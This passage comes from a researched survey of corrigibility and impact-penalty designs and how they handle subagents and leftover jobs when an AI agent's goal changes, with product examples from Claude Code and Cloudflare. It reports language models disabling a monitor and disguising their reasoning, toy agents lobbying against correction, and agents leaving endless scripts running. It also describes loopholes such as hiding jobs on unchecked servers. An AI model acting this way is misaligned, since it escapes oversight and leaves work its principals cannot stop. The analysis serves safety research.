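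Armstrong objected that once the subagent exists, the agent can still do nothing for ever without incurring a penalty. The penalty would therefore have to apply during construction, and he described a way to avoid that too. Suppose building the subagent takes N turns. If the agent finishes on time, the subagent holds the agent back for one turn and then starts pursuing the goal. If the agent pauses for a turn and finishes late, the subagent starts immediately. Either way, the subagent starts pursuing the goal on the same turn, so at every point during construction the agent's prospects are the same whether it builds or pauses, and the numerator of the penalty is zero.

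Armstrong also rejected the claim that the subagent would defeat its own purpose, because it can cripple the agent so that all the agent's actions lead to the same result, then pursue the goal without limit. Turner largely agreed with Armstrong that an agent able to restrict its own future actions can undermine the penalty. He was more hopeful about a repair, because earlier objections had turned out to be problems with particular design choices that he had been able to fix. Armstrong answered, half jokingly, that the same history could be told as a series of penalties that people had trusted until he broke them.

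Other researchers objected to the revision. In simple deterministic worlds, it comes close to penalising the agent for reaching any state that is good for its goal, so depending on λ the agent may do nothing useful or ignore the penalty. It also doesn't protect a vase that has no bearing on the agent's goal, which was the original purpose of these methods. Turner came to think it somewhat more likely than not that the problem had no clean solution. He has since added a note to his reply saying that he had treated reward functions as if they specified an agent's goal, which he now considers a serious misconception about how training works. If he is right, Armstrong's trick mainly concerns agents that explicitly plan to maximise the penalised reward. A trained agent might never discover the trick, but then the formula would also be less useful for predicting what the agent will do.

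A reader of Armstrong's illustrated post also suggested removing the comparison with doing nothing, but recognized that the agent would then try to stop people around it from getting better at the auxiliary goals. On this view, the penalty has a loophole because it doesn't distinguish subagents from people. The reader compared this to a couple whose son breaks a vase. Whether the parents are responsible depends on many things, including the boy's age, and a robust penalty might need just as much detail about its environment. Turner thought responsibility was a distraction from measuring impact. Holtman had meanwhile tried to handle subagents by adding a penalty clause to a corrigible agent's utility function in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019).

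*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) makes progress on a different difficulty, choosing the weight. It adjusts λ while the agent is running, using a statistical method that limits how often undesirable outcomes occur in the long run. This addresses Armstrong and Levinstein's worry about μ better than lowering μ step by step. The paper also replaces the attainable values with arbitrary scoring functions. But the method still measures impact as a distance from a baseline action, so an agent that takes the baseline action seems to incur no penalty for a subagent it has already started. The method could protect against this only if the subagent's behaviour were counted among the undesirable outcomes.

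### When the goal changes

None of this work tests what happens to an agent's leftover subagents, processes and commitments when somebody replaces its goal. The formulas have implications for this case, but these are inferences that an experiment might contradict.

Before the change, a penalty on losses of ability gives the purchasing agent a reason to keep its jobs stoppable, which utility indifference doesn't. Suppose the agent has 3,600 euros to spend, parts A and B each cost 12 euros, and one auxiliary goal is to own as many units of part B as possible by 17:00. If the agent does nothing, it could still buy 300 units of part B. If it schedules an hourly job for part A that it can cancel, it could delete the job at the next step and still buy about 300. If it places an uncancellable standing order that will use up the money, it could buy none. The penalty is therefore almost zero for the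 cancellable job and large for the standing order. The agent doesn't have to expect the company to want part B, because that goal is only one of many that designers might pick at random.

This reason has limits. The penalty measures what the agent could stop, regardless of whether the company could stop the job too, so an agent that moved the job to a server only it could access would incur no extra penalty. Long rollouts also remove most of the advantage, because they penalize delayed effects by assuming that the agent won't step in to prevent them. In a rollout where the agent schedules the job and then does nothing until 17:00, the cancellable job spends the money just as the standing order does.

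After the change, the main question is whether halting a leftover counts as impact. Suppose the price of part A drops below 12 euros just after 11:00 and stays there, so the hourly job has bought nothing yet but will buy 300 units by 17:00. For simplicity, the penalty is one point for each unit by which the company's stock of part A differs from the baseline. The comparison is for 17:00 in every row except the fourth.

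| Baseline | Penalty for leaving the job running | Penalty for deleting it at 11:01 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state at 9:00 | 300 | 0 |
| Inaction since 9:00 | 300 | 0 |
| Inaction since 11:00 | 0 | 300 |
| Stepwise inaction, looking one step ahead | 0 | 0 |
| Stepwise inaction, with rollouts until 17:00 | 0 | 300 |

Under the stepwise baseline, the agent is never penalized for leaving the job running, because that counts as doing nothing. Deleting the job avoids a penalty only if the agent looks no further than the next minute. With rollouts, the agent is penalized for deleting it, because the company would end up with 300 fewer units of part A than if the agent did nothing. The agent was already penalized 300 points at 9:05, when it scheduled the job. A shared budget could still make deletion worthwhile if the extra units of part B were worth more than the penalty.

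Krakovna, Turner and their colleagues wanted the agent to leave alone processes that are already under way, which is the right behaviour in the sushi example. But at 11:01 the hourly job is also under way, and a baseline that starts from the current situation contains no information about who started it. The agent therefore has as much reason to leave its own leftover job running as to leave the sushi alone.

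The inaction baseline does contain this information if it goes back to 9:00, because the job doesn't exist in a world where the agent never acted. It also protects other people's jobs. If the production department has scheduled its own purchases of part A, they happen in the baseline world too, so the agent gains nothing by deleting them. Under the starting-state baseline, any purchase of part A moves the stock away from its 9:00 level, so the agent would have a reason to delete the production department's job along with its own.

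The result depends on when the inaction baseline begins. Designers who treat a new goal as a new episode would probably restart the baseline at 11:00, which would make the leftover part of the normal course of events. Armstrong and Levinstein's baseline is what would have happened if the AI had never been turned on, so a change of goal doesn't affect it.

Even a baseline that goes back to 9:00 can reward the agent for undoing too much. The incentive to delete the job is the same one that made the agent put the rescued vase back on the belt. Deleting the job is useful, but the incentive also gives the agent a reason to undo results of the old goal that the company wants to keep. If the agent had bought 50 units of part A at 10:00 and the company still had a use for them, the agent would have a reason to get rid of them.

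The agent also has to keep estimating what the world would be like if it had never acted, which gets harder the longer it works. In the AXRP interview, Krakovna said that doing nothing is usually well defined in toy environments but much less so in the real world, which she saw as a possible obstacle to using such penalties in realistic settings. A purchasing agent that has run for a year may have changed which suppliers the company uses, what they charge and which staff it employs to deal with them. Any estimate of how many units of part A the company would own if the agent had never run would be largely guesswork.

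Designers could keep the stepwise baseline but not penalize the agent for stopping anything it started. They would then need a record of what the agent started, and they would again have to decide whether a process it set off indirectly was more like a helper or a boulder.

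## Designs that make an agent answer for its subagents (2019–2025)

An impact penalty counts a subagent only through the subagent's effects on the world or on its creator's abilities. From 2019, several researchers tried to make an agent directly responsible for the agents it creates, either through its reward or through a definition of shutdown that includes them. Three of the six designs below cover only shutdown, but a company that switches from part A to part B needs the agent and its subagents to keep working under a new goal.

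### A minimum for the next goal

Holtman's *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* uses a simulated car factory. Its agent earns 2 for every petrol car and 1 for every electric car until people press a button, after which each new petrol car counts −2. This is closer to redirection than most shutdown models, because the factory keeps running and only its product changes. Without a correction, the agent builds slightly fewer cars and lobbies people to delay pressing the button.

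Holtman's correction is a payment at the moment of the press:

f = V(old reward) − V(new reward),

where V is the total the agent could expect from then on. This is a form of utility indifference, and it stops the lobbying. It also brings back the familiar problem with subagents. In one simulation, the agent can build a second assembly line run by a subagent that makes only petrol cars. A subagent that obeys a stop signal costs the same as one that ignores it, and the corrected agent has no preference between them.

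The remedy is a second term, which applies before the press:

g = −10,000 if V(new reward) is below a minimum τ, and 0 otherwise.

The agent now has to keep the world in a state from which the new reward could still reach τ. With an unstoppable petrol line, it would lose 20 points per step after the press, more than the 10 it could earn from electric cars, so it builds the stoppable line. The penalty doesn't depend on when people press the button, so it gives the agent no reason to lobby. When Holtman tried giving the agent only 90% of f, it still built the stoppable line but lobbied a little, as one would expect from the earlier analysis of partial compensation.

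g is defined without reference to subagents, so it doesn't require a definition of them. Its strength depends on τ. In the earlier purchasing example, the standing order brought in one more unit of part A than the cancellable arrangement, but left enough money for only 40 units of part B, compared with 250 under the cancellable arrangement. The agent therefore chooses the cancellable arrangement if τ is 100 units of part B, but places the standing order if τ is 30. The agent also has to calculate V for the new reward before anyone presses the button, so the company would have to specify part B in advance.

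Even with g in place, the agent sends its stop signal only after the press. The signal takes one step to arrive, so the second line builds ten more unwanted cars. The uncorrected agent foresees the press and sends the signal a step early.

The minimum also misses work that the new reward doesn't count. A subagent that builds only petrol engines, for example, can go on filling a warehouse after the press, because the new reward counts only complete cars. Holtman suggests a penalty for any subagent that the agent created and that cannot be stopped, but doesn't simulate one. The penalty would need definitions of "created by the agent" and "stopped" with as few loopholes as possible.

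His proof of corrigibility does not close this gap. It assumes that capable agents will avoid unstoppable subagents anyway, because they are unsure which subgoals they will pursue next and will want helpers they can retarget. That seems plausible for helpers the agent expects to reassign, but it gives the agent no reason to let the company reassign them. He also suggests making components with a stop function cheaper than those without. This could work even on an indifferent agent, since it chose the fixed job only because that job was worth slightly more.

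The proof also assumes that the agent can keep its reward function intact. In one simulation, a magical cat offers the agent extra petrol cars if it creates a successor without the correction f. The agent refuses four cars but accepts six. When Holtman added a penalty of 10,000 for any change to the reward function, the cat had to offer about 5,000 cars. He warns that such a large penalty could make an agent devote a lot of resources to protecting its reward function from unlikely accidents.

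### When other people depend on the work

Stopping a process is harder when people outside the agent's control have joined in. Holtman imagines an agent that starts and subsidises a hobby club whose members enjoy building petrol engines, which then go into the agent's cars. After the button press, the agent will probably stop the subsidies. It is less clear whether the agent may disband the club, or whether it has to stop the members from starting another with their own money. Holtman suggests property rights as a starting point, so that the agent would stop only processes in the parts of the world it owns. Under that rule, the purchasing agent could delete its hourly job, but it would have to negotiate the order for part A with the supplier, who also has rights in it.

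Yudkowsky's requirement of abortable plans addresses this before the plan starts. Every plan, and everything it creates, should be abortable with low impact. Under this rule, the hobby club might have needed an agreement on what happens when the money stops. Before scheduling the hourly job, the purchasing agent would need a way to delete it, and it couldn't dispatch a shipment that nobody can recall. Whether the order meets the requirement depends on whether a fee of 120 euros counts as low impact.

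This requirement covers scheduled jobs and contracts as well as subagents, because it applies whether or not the thing created makes decisions. But it is a condition on plans and comes with no reward formula or proof. Designers still need a measure of low impact, and the agent still needs a reason to meet the condition.

### Including subagents in the shutdown

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, count an agent as shut down only when it and all its subagents have stopped. In their model, the agent acts, a person requests shutdown or doesn't, and the agent then decides whether to obey. The model separates the decision to obey from the shutdown itself, so an agent may try to obey and fail because of subagents it created earlier.

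They set three conditions:

- **Obedience:** if the person requests shutdown, it happens with probability 1. In symbols, P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1, where H = 0 is the request and S = 0 is shutdown. The "do" means that somebody sets the request from outside, so the condition applies even to an agent that has made sure nobody will ask.
- **Vigilance:** the person requests shutdown whenever, given what they know, they should expect a better outcome from it than from letting the agent continue. The agent has to ensure that this holds.
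- **Caution:** the person's expected utility if the agent shuts down is at least 0, where 0 is a neutral level.

Carey and Everitt prove that an agent meeting all three conditions gives the person an expected utility of at least 0. Whenever continuing would be worse than shutdown, the person asks the agent to shut down and it does. The result is therefore at least as good as always shutting down, which has an expected utility of at least 0 under the caution condition.

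Caution matters most for work the agent has already delegated. Suppose the purchasing agent signs a contract that will cost the company 3,000 euros to continue and 5,000 to cancel, with no other gains or losses. A vigilant company lets the contract continue because that is cheaper. The company still loses 3,000 euros, even though the agent would have obeyed a request to stop. Caution rules out this policy because stopping would leave the company 5,000 euros worse off. To satisfy the condition, the agent would need to secure a shorter notice period or cheaper cancellation terms before signing. However, caution only limits the expected loss from stopping. If stopping carried a 10% chance of losing 5,000 euros and a 90% chance of gaining 600, the expected gain would be 40 euros and the agent would pass.

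The definition does not specify what counts as a subagent or what stopping involves. Carey and Everitt note that switching off a system that runs an electricity network may be dangerous, and that switching off one that has outsourced its work may achieve nothing. They write that the agent should ideally stop influencing the world and responsibly return control to the user.

They also compare algorithms that might meet the conditions. Taylor's causal indifference handles subagents better than ordinary indifference does. The agent maximises

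E[R_N | do(no request)] + E[R_S | do(request)],

where R_N is its task reward and R_S is −k if anything is still running after a request. In the earlier shutdown model, the fixed job would score 100 − k and the stoppable job 99, so any k above 1 makes the agent choose the stoppable job. The agent also has no incentive to influence the request, because both cases count whatever it does. But the method doesn't give it a reason to keep people informed, so it might never mention a job that they would want to stop.

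Carey and Everitt's algorithm maximises the task reward subject to the three conditions, so it satisfies them if any policy can. But vigilance and caution refer to the person's true utility, and Carey and Everitt acknowledge that a designer who could write down that utility could simply have the agent maximise it.

### Rewarding the agent as if it had refused the update

The corrigibility transformation in Hudson's paper takes almost any goal and produces a version that accepts updates. An update can be a shutdown or a switch to another goal, and nobody has to specify the new goal in advance. The construction has four steps:

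1. When the agent chooses an action, it immediately receives the total reward it predicts under the original goal. Its own discount factor is 0, so it cares only about this payment.
2. Every action comes in two versions. Version a₀ rejects any update that arrives through the official channels, at no cost, and version a₁ accepts it.
3. Both versions earn the amount predicted for a₀.
4. The accepting version earns a small bonus, δ.

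If G is the original goal and Q_G(s, a₀) is the reward predicted under it, the new reward is

R_C(s, aᵢ) = Q_G(s, a₀) + δ · 1[i = 1],

where 1[i = 1] equals 1 if the agent accepts updates and 0 if it rejects them.

Suppose an agent can walk straight to a target, past a tile that may send a shutdown signal, or take a detour to disable the tile first. Going straight is worth 100 if the agent refuses shutdown and 50 if it accepts. The detour is worth 95 either way. Under the original goal, the agent does best by going straight and refusing. If designers remove the option to refuse, it does best by taking the detour. With the transformed reward and δ = 1, going straight is worth 100 if the agent refuses and 101 if it accepts, while the detour is worth 95 if it refuses and 96 if it accepts. The agent therefore goes straight and accepts. The detour lowers the reward by 5 and protects the agent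 only from a signal that, in this calculation, it can already refuse without penalty.

This works only if every way of blocking updates has some downside for the agent. Hudson notes that the transformation doesn't discourage blocking that has none. If a server that nobody checks costs the same as the usual one, the purchasing agent has no reason to avoid it, and if it costs less, the agent will probably use it.

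### The recursive version

The basic transformation gives the agent a reason to avoid redirectable helpers. The agent's calculation lets it refuse its own updates, but not those that people send to a helper. A redirectable helper worth 99 if left alone might be worth only 60 once the agent allows for the chance that the company redirects it, while a fixed helper is still worth 100.

The recursive version therefore makes two changes. The option to reject updates now extends to all secondary agents, meaning those the agent creates, those they create, and so on. This restores the value of the redirectable helper to 99. The second change is a penalty for creating agents that are not recursively corrigible:

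R_P(s, a) = Q_G(s, a) − δ_P · 1[a ∈ A_NRC]

R_RC(s, aᵢ) = Q_P(s, a₀) + δ · 1[i = 1]

Here A_NRC is the set of actions that create such agents, and Q_P is the value of an action under the penalised reward R_P. Both rewards again have a discount factor of 0. The penalty δ_P must exceed the difference between the highest and lowest possible values of Q_G. If those values are 100 and 0, δ_P could be 101. The fixed helper is then worth −1 and the redirectable one 99, or 100 with the bonus for accepting updates.

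Hudson's Theorem 3.6 makes two claims about this reward. The first is that it is recursively corrigible for every original goal that doesn't value the agent's having a particular goal for its own sake. The proof is short. The agent's payment depends on what would happen if it rejected updates, so a guarantee that its goal would survive them wouldn't change its choices. The penalty is larger than anything it could gain from an action in A_NRC, so it never prefers one. (This presumably requires that it always has some other action available.)

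The second claim is that the agent performs as well as before until the first update signal arrives. This requires Condition 1, under which an action in a given environment has the same consequences whatever the agent's goal. But the theorem compares performance with the penalised goal, not the original one, so the comparison leaves out the loss in the example, where the agent has given up the fixed helper worth 100 for one worth 99.

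Condition 1 can fail when others respond to the agent's goal. Hudson expects such failures mostly to favour corrigible agents, because people will be more willing to cooperate with them. But a supplier might be less willing to deal with a buyer whose goal could change before it pays, just as Bostrom's trading partners want assurance that an agent will honour its commitments. The condition also seems to fail if subagents read their parent's current goal from a shared file, since changing the parent's goal would then change what the subagents do. The proof of corrigibility doesn't need Condition 1, so only the performance claim is at risk.

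Most of the difficulty is in specifying A_NRC, which Hudson assumes is known. Hudson leaves a full definition of which actions create agents outside the paper's scope and suggests, as a short-term approximation, including actions that train a neural network on an incorrigible goal. The purchasing agent in the running example starts its helpers by sending instructions to an existing model, without training a network, so none of its actions would be in that set. A broader set would run into the gaps that Soares and colleagues expected in any penalty on subagents, and even a penalty of 101 has no effect on actions outside the set.

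### What the experiments tested

In the first of Hudson's gridworlds, the agent has to cross two tiles that each have a 90% chance of sending a shutdown signal. Only one of the signals comes through an official channel. The agent can disable each tile by pressing a button, and Hudson wanted it to disable only the unofficial one. After 64 training runs, agents with the transformed reward accepted an official shutdown in 89% of tests with both tiles active, close to the 90% maximum. Standard agents did so in 6% of tests, and a large reward for shutting down raised this only to 9%. Agents that couldn't refuse a shutdown took a detour to press the button for the official tile in 62.5% of tests. The transformation was meant to give agents nothing to gain from this detour.

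The second gridworld is the fruit-picking task described earlier, in which collecting supervised unripe fruit can trigger a change of goal. Where fruit was scarcest, agents with the transformed reward accepted a new goal in 95% of tests, compared with 74% for agents with a large reward for updates. This result is more relevant to redirection because the agent continues under its new goal.

An August 2026 version of the paper adds an experiment with three language models, including Kimi-K2.5. The models had to pass coding tests that they could pass only by cheating, while a monitor read their reasoning. When they could disable the monitor, they did so 73% of the time on average. With a prompt based on the transformation, this fell to 1%. But the prompt told them to "act as though you will disable the monitor" without actually disabling it, so much of the fall may reflect compliance. The fall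 in attempts to disguise their reasoning, from about 17% to 0.1%, is more interesting because the prompt didn't mention disguise in its description of the goal. Most of those attempts came from Kimi-K2.5.

None of these experiments tests the recursive version, because the agents can't create other agents and no action incurs the penalty δ_P. So far, only the theorem supports that version, and it takes the list of forbidden actions as given.

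### Passing ranked objectives to every subagent

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, deals with subagents by having them inherit their creator's values. At each step, the agent can propose an action and wait for a person's approval, act without approval, or switch itself off. It has five objectives, in order of priority:

1. waiting for approval;
2. leaving the chance that the off-switch works unchanged;
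3. sending only true messages;
4. keeping its impact low;
5. doing its task.

The agent maximises a weighted sum of these objectives. The weights fall steeply enough that no gain on the task can make up for acting without approval. The fourth objective uses attainable utility preservation with the stepwise inaction baseline, which a subagent can get around, so protection against bad subagents has to come from elsewhere.

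In the multi-step version, an agent creates a subagent through an explicit action called "spawn", which starts a new process with its own policy. The policy can consist of source code, model weights or a prompt. This definition is broader than Hudson's approximation and would include the purchasing agent's helpers. Nayebi requires every spawned agent to be corrigible and defines the spawn action so that the new agent inherits all five objectives. The proof therefore assumes this inheritance rather than deriving it from the agent's incentives. Choosing "off" moves the whole game into a state that never changes again, so a subagent cannot keep working after its parent stops.

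The main theorem bounds the chance that, at some point in T steps, the agent acts without approval, switches itself off, lies or has an irreversible impact:

P(failure) ≤ ε · C · (1 + γ⁻¹ + γ⁻² + … + γ^−(T−1)).

Here ε combines errors in the learned objectives and in planning, C depends on how far apart the weights are, and γ is the discount factor.

The conditions on this result are much stricter than they first appear, because they can hold only if γ is below 1/9. The theorem requires certain safety margins between the weights to exceed 2Bγ/(1 − γ), where B is the sum of the weights, with the task's weight scaled by its largest possible payoff. One of these margins is smaller than α₄, the weight on low impact, while B is more than 4α₄ because it includes α₄ and three larger weights. So 8γ/(1 − γ) must be below 1, which requires γ < 1/9. Such an agent gives a reward one step away less than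 a ninth of its full weight. Even at γ = 1/9, the bracket in the bound exceeds 400 million for ten steps, and it is larger for any smaller γ. The bound is therefore informative about an agent that works all day only if the errors are tiny.

The bound also applies to the failures of a single agent. If ten subagents each have the same bound, the chance that at least one fails could be up to ten times as high.

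Nayebi then considers an attacker who overwrites a subagent's values, and proves that no algorithm can decide, for every possible agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility. The proof takes an arbitrary computer program and builds an agent that commits one violation if the program finishes and otherwise does nothing. An algorithm that could always predict the violation could also tell whether any given program will finish, which Turing showed to be impossible.

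This rules out a universal test, but people can still verify particular agents. Anyone who reads the purchasing agent's scheduler entry can tell that it will buy 50 units whenever the price is below 12 euros. The result matters more for subagents that can write and run arbitrary code. For these, Nayebi proposes checking only a limited number of steps and argues that this can be done efficiently, though a script that waits until after the last checked step to act would pass.

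The paper's claims about practical use have become more modest. The 2025 version calls the framework "implementable" and suggests ways to measure each objective in current language models. The version published in February 2026 says its results are not a turn-key solution for these models.

### Preferences that ignore when the agent stops

Thornley's POST-agency proposal (2025) changes the agent's preferences about its own shutdown but doesn't cover its subagents. POST stands for "preferences only between same-length trajectories", where a trajectory is the agent's whole life up to shutdown. The agent can prefer one eight-hour life to another, but it has no preference between an eight-hour life and a two-hour one. Under some further conditions, it acts as if it couldn't affect the chance of shutdown at any moment, so it won't give anything up to prevent shutdown.

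The effect on a subagent that outlasts the agent depends on whether the agent values purchases made after its own shutdown. Suppose the company shuts the purchasing agent down at 11:00, and compare two lives that both end then, one in which the agent has deleted the hourly job and one in which the job continues. If the agent values all the units of part A bought by 17:00, it prefers to leave the job running. Hiding the job on a server that nobody checks is again worth up to 45 units, a motive that utility indifference had removed. If the agent values only purchases made before its shutdown, it has no reason either to hide the job or to delete it.

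POST also leaves the incentive to resist redirection in place. An agent that switches to part B at 11:00 and runs until 17:00 runs for exactly as long as one that keeps buying part A. It can therefore prefer to keep buying part A and accept a loss to do so. Hudson separately objects that such an agent treats even a very small chance of surviving a shutdown command as certain.

### Which designs cover a new goal

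| Design | What counts as a subagent | What the agent gets rewarded for | What the proof establishes | Main assumption | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holtman | No definition; any process that leaves too little for the new goal counts | The old goal, then the new one, with a payment at the switch and a penalty below the minimum | The switch works as intended; nothing on subagents in general | Agents avoid unstoppable subagents anyway | Redirection to a goal fixed in advance, and shutdown |
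| Yudkowsky's abortable plans | Everything a plan creates | No formula | No proof | A measure of low impact | Both, as a requirement |
| Carey and Everitt | No definition, but shutdown includes all subagents | The task, within three conditions | Expected benefit to the person is at least 0 | Knowledge of the person's true utility | Shutdown |
| Hudson, recursive version | Agents created by the agent or its descendants | Predicted reward as if it rejected updates, with a bonus for accepting them | The agent never prefers a forbidden creation | A complete list of forbidden actions | Redirection and shutdown |
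| Nayebi | Any new process with its own policy | Five ranked objectives | A bound on one agent's failures | Every subagent inherits the objectives | Shutdown |
| Thornley | No definition | Its goal, compared only across lives of equal length | The agent won't pay to change when it shuts down | Its preferences have the required form | Shutdown |

A company could try to use a shutdown design for redirection by stopping everything and starting again with part B. Carey and Everitt consider shutdown the key to the general problem, partly because a system that has shut down is unlikely to resist further corrections. But stopping everything would also end a search for reliable metalworking firms that could have been useful for part B, and the company would still have to deal with the order for part A.

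With Hudson's recursive version, the helpers could keep what they have learned and accept the new goal, but somebody has to send the goal to each of them, and the theorem doesn't cover how that happens. Once the purchasing agent has its new goal, it has a reason to redirect any helper that could find part B, but it usually still has little reason to track down the others.

The hourly job needs separate treatment because it has no goal that anyone could update. It might count as a subagent under Nayebi's definition, since source code can be a policy, but a script that compares a price with 12 euros can't inherit five ranked objectives. Of these proposals, only Yudkowsky's would expressly have required the purchasing agent to arrange for the job's cancellation when scheduling it at 9:05.

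## What language-model agents leave running, and whether they clear it up (2023–2026)

Language-model agents routinely launch subagents, run shell commands (instructions to the operating system) and schedule jobs for later. Whether this work changes when an agent's instructions change depends largely on the defaults its developers choose. There is less evidence about what the models themselves do with old work when they have the chance to stop it.

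### How delegated work starts and what ends it

Claude Code is an agent that writes and runs software, made by the AI company Anthropic using its Claude models. The user types an instruction, and Claude works on it for a "turn", calling tools until it has an answer. As of late 2026, a subagent that Claude starts from the main conversation runs in the background by default, so Claude and the user can carry on with other things. The subagent works from a brief that Claude writes when it hands over the task, and doesn't see the conversation itself.

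If the purchasing agent ran on Claude Code, each supplier search would be a subagent with its own brief to look for part A. The company's new instruction at 11:00 would go only into the main conversation. Claude would have to connect it to the searches and message each one. A subagent treats such a message as ordinary direction, even halfway through a task, so redirection works if Claude sends it. The user can also open a subagent's transcript and type the correction there. A "fork", a subagent that starts with a copy of the whole conversation, doesn't automatically receive later instructions either, because its copy includes only what came before it started.

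Whether the old work stops also depends on how the user sends the new instruction. While Anthropic's Claude is working, pressing Enter queues a message, which Claude reads once the current tool calls finish. Esc interrupts the turn. Ctrl+Enter sends the queued message at once, and if Claude is waiting for shell commands or subagents, these usually move to the background and keep running. In older versions, this shortcut interrupted the turn instead. The new behaviour is sensible when the user only wants to add a detail, since an interruption would waste work. But when the message is "buy part B instead", the fastest way to send it leaves work on the old goal running.

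In Claude Code, Claude can stop a subagent with a tool, and the user can stop it from a list of tasks. The user's stop is harder to reverse. If Claude stopped the subagent, a later message from Claude can restart it with its full history, including the old instructions. A message from another subagent with the messaging tool can also restart it, and the sender might not know that the goal has changed. If the user stopped it, Claude Code refuses such messages and tells Claude that the subagent was cancelled, at least until the user resumes it.

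In Claude Code, subagents can start other subagents, by default up to three layers below the main conversation. A session normally allows 20 subagents to run at a time, with no limit on the total. In an interactive terminal session, a subagent that has started others waits for their results before finishing. When a script runs Claude Code, a subagent waits only for those it started in the foreground. A background subagent can outlast the subagent that started it and then report to the main conversation, which didn't start it.

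A background shell command can't be given new instructions, so somebody has to stop it if the goal changes. In Claude Code, a command that exceeds its time limit normally moves to the background instead of stopping as it would in other software. In a local session with a user present, it can then run indefinitely. The command ends by itself when it finishes, when it has written more than 5 gigabytes of output or when Claude Code exits. Moving the session to the background doesn't count as exiting.

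Scheduled tasks in Claude Code are prompts that Claude receives again at set times. Anthropic makes recurring tasks expire after seven days, with one last run, to limit how long a forgotten one can continue. The hourly job that buys part A would run about 168 times in seven days. If each run bought 50 units at just under 12 euros each, the company would buy 8,400 units for about 100,000 euros. Closing the session stops the runs, but resuming it restores any task that hasn't expired.

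Unlike a script that only compares a price with 12 euros, Claude has a chance to notice at 12:00 that the stored prompt is out of date, because it reads the prompt in the same conversation as the 11:00 instruction. Delayed starts make this chance less useful. To spread the load on its servers, Anthropic starts recurring tasks late by up to half the interval between runs, with a maximum of 30 minutes. The 11:00 purchase could therefore come due at 11:25, when the company using Claude believes that the morning's purchases are over.

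If the user asks for a repeating task without giving a prompt, Claude Code supplies one telling Claude to continue unfinished work from the conversation. This default prompt allows irreversible actions only if they continue something already authorised in the conversation. But the 9:00 instruction to buy part A is still there, so the safeguard works only if Claude connects that instruction with the later one that withdrew it. Users can replace the default prompt with a file of their own, and edits to the file take effect at the next run. This lets them redirect the job without finding and deleting the job itself. The shared file that would give a subagent its parent's current goal would work the same way.

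Users can also run whole sessions in the background, without a terminal. Anthropic lists these on a screen called agent view, where every prompt typed into the main input starts a new session. A user who types "buy part B instead" there gets a second agent that buys part B, while the first continues with part A. To redirect the first, the user has to select its row and reply, and the reply waits in a queue if the session is busy. Replying "/stop" ends the session immediately. Subagents don't get their own rows, so many more agents can be running than the screen shows.

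The agent can also lose track of what it has started. If a user moves a session to the background without waiting for a shell command to finish, Claude Code may stop the command, and Claude then has no record that it began. Anthropic warns that Claude may run it again. If the command had already sent an order to a supplier, running it again could place a second order.

Work in the cloud lasts longer still. Anthropic offers scheduled tasks that run there at set times, when another program calls them, or when something happens in a GitHub repository. Closing a session on the user's machine doesn't affect them. A newer feature may help users redirect work across machines. It lets Claude list the user's other sessions, including those in the cloud, and send them messages. Anthropic describes this as a way to pass on findings and status, but Claude could presumably send a new goal the same way.

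Cloudflare, which runs software for other companies on its network, offers developers tools for building agents that run on its servers. Cloudflare's *Agents SDK adds background sub-agents and a unified turn entry point* introduces "detached" runs, in which a subagent keeps working after the turn that started it ends. The run survives software updates and the removal of the parent agent from memory. By default it can last up to 24 hours, and the developer's code can cancel it earlier using its identifier. If a search for part A began at 9:00 and the company searching for it no longer wanted the part at 11:00, the search could therefore continue for another 22 hours.

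A detached run can also bring the old goal back if the developer turns on notifications, because a finished run then puts a message into the parent's conversation for the model to react to. That evening, the agent might learn of an excellent price for part A while it is supposed to be buying part B. The same release fixed a fault that had caused healthy subagents to be abandoned after a software update. The fix is an improvement for most purposes, but it also removes one way that leftover subagents used to end by accident.

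Cloudflare's *Long-running agents* describes agents that exist for months but run only when something wakes them. When the platform removes an agent from memory, its in-memory timers and open web requests disappear, but its schedules stay in a database and wake it again. In one example, a project manager agent sets up its daily and half-hourly jobs in a routine that runs whenever the agent starts. If an administrator deleted one of those jobs but left the routine alone, the job would presumably return at the next start.

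| Delegated work | How a changed instruction reaches it | What ends it if nobody intervenes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code subagent | Claude or the user sends it a message | It finishes, fails or reaches a turn limit |
| Claude Code background command | It can't; somebody has to stop it | It finishes, writes too much output or Claude Code exits |
| Claude Code scheduled task | Claude may notice the conflict at the next run | It expires after seven days |
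| Claude Code background session | The user replies to that session | It finishes, or the machine shuts down |
| Cloudflare detached run | Apparently only through code that the developer writes | It finishes or reaches its limit, 24 hours by default |

Permissions can also remain in force after the user changes an instruction. In the command-line version of Devin, a coding agent, Cognition lets background subagents use any tool that the user has already approved during the session. They can't use other tools or request permission for them. This prevents a subagent from expanding its powers, but a subagent that already has the tools it needs for the old task can continue without a permission request, which would have given the user a chance to mention the change. To cancel a subagent, the user has to open a panel, select the subagent and press a different key from the one that interrupts the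 main agent.

This is how the companies intend their products to behave, and the details change between versions. In practice, a cancel command may or may not stop the work.

### Two endless scripts and a scheduled job

For *Agents of Chaos*, twenty AI researchers spent two weeks in early 2026 trying to make six agents fail. The agents ran continuously on OpenClaw, an open-source framework that connects a language model to tools, memory, a scheduler and messaging services. Each had its own virtual machine and could run any shell command. Ash and Flux, the two agents in the fourth case study, used Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

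The fourth case study tested whether someone other than an agent's owner could get it to work endlessly. In the first of four attempts, a researcher asked Ash to keep checking its files until none had changed recently. Ash found one changed file, waited about three minutes and stopped, which was reasonable. In the second, Ash had to record the time of its last check in a file and also watch that file for signs that it was out of date, so every check changed the file.

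Ash gave this job to the two endless scripts mentioned earlier, one to watch the file and one to update it. It listed the problems that ten such files would cause, then left both scripts running and offered to build a version that could handle more files.

In the third attempt, Ash and Flux had a conversation that ended by itself after about six minutes. In the fourth, the researcher told each agent to answer whatever the other posted. They continued for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens (the pieces of words that a model reads and writes). They also designed a coordination protocol that nobody had requested, and Flux scheduled a job to check indefinitely for new messages from Ash.

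The agents used few tokens compared with some of the trading simulations by Arike and colleagues, which run to more than 100,000 tokens each. It is more worrying that neither the scripts nor the scheduled job had an end date, and that someone other than the owner had caused the agents to create them. An owner who later gave Ash a new goal might not know there was anything to stop.

One example shows that an agent with ordinary tools can turn a passing request into permanent background work. It doesn't establish how often this happens, particularly when the people making the requests are trying to provoke it. Ash also arguably did what the researcher asked, since the request for monitoring had no natural end.

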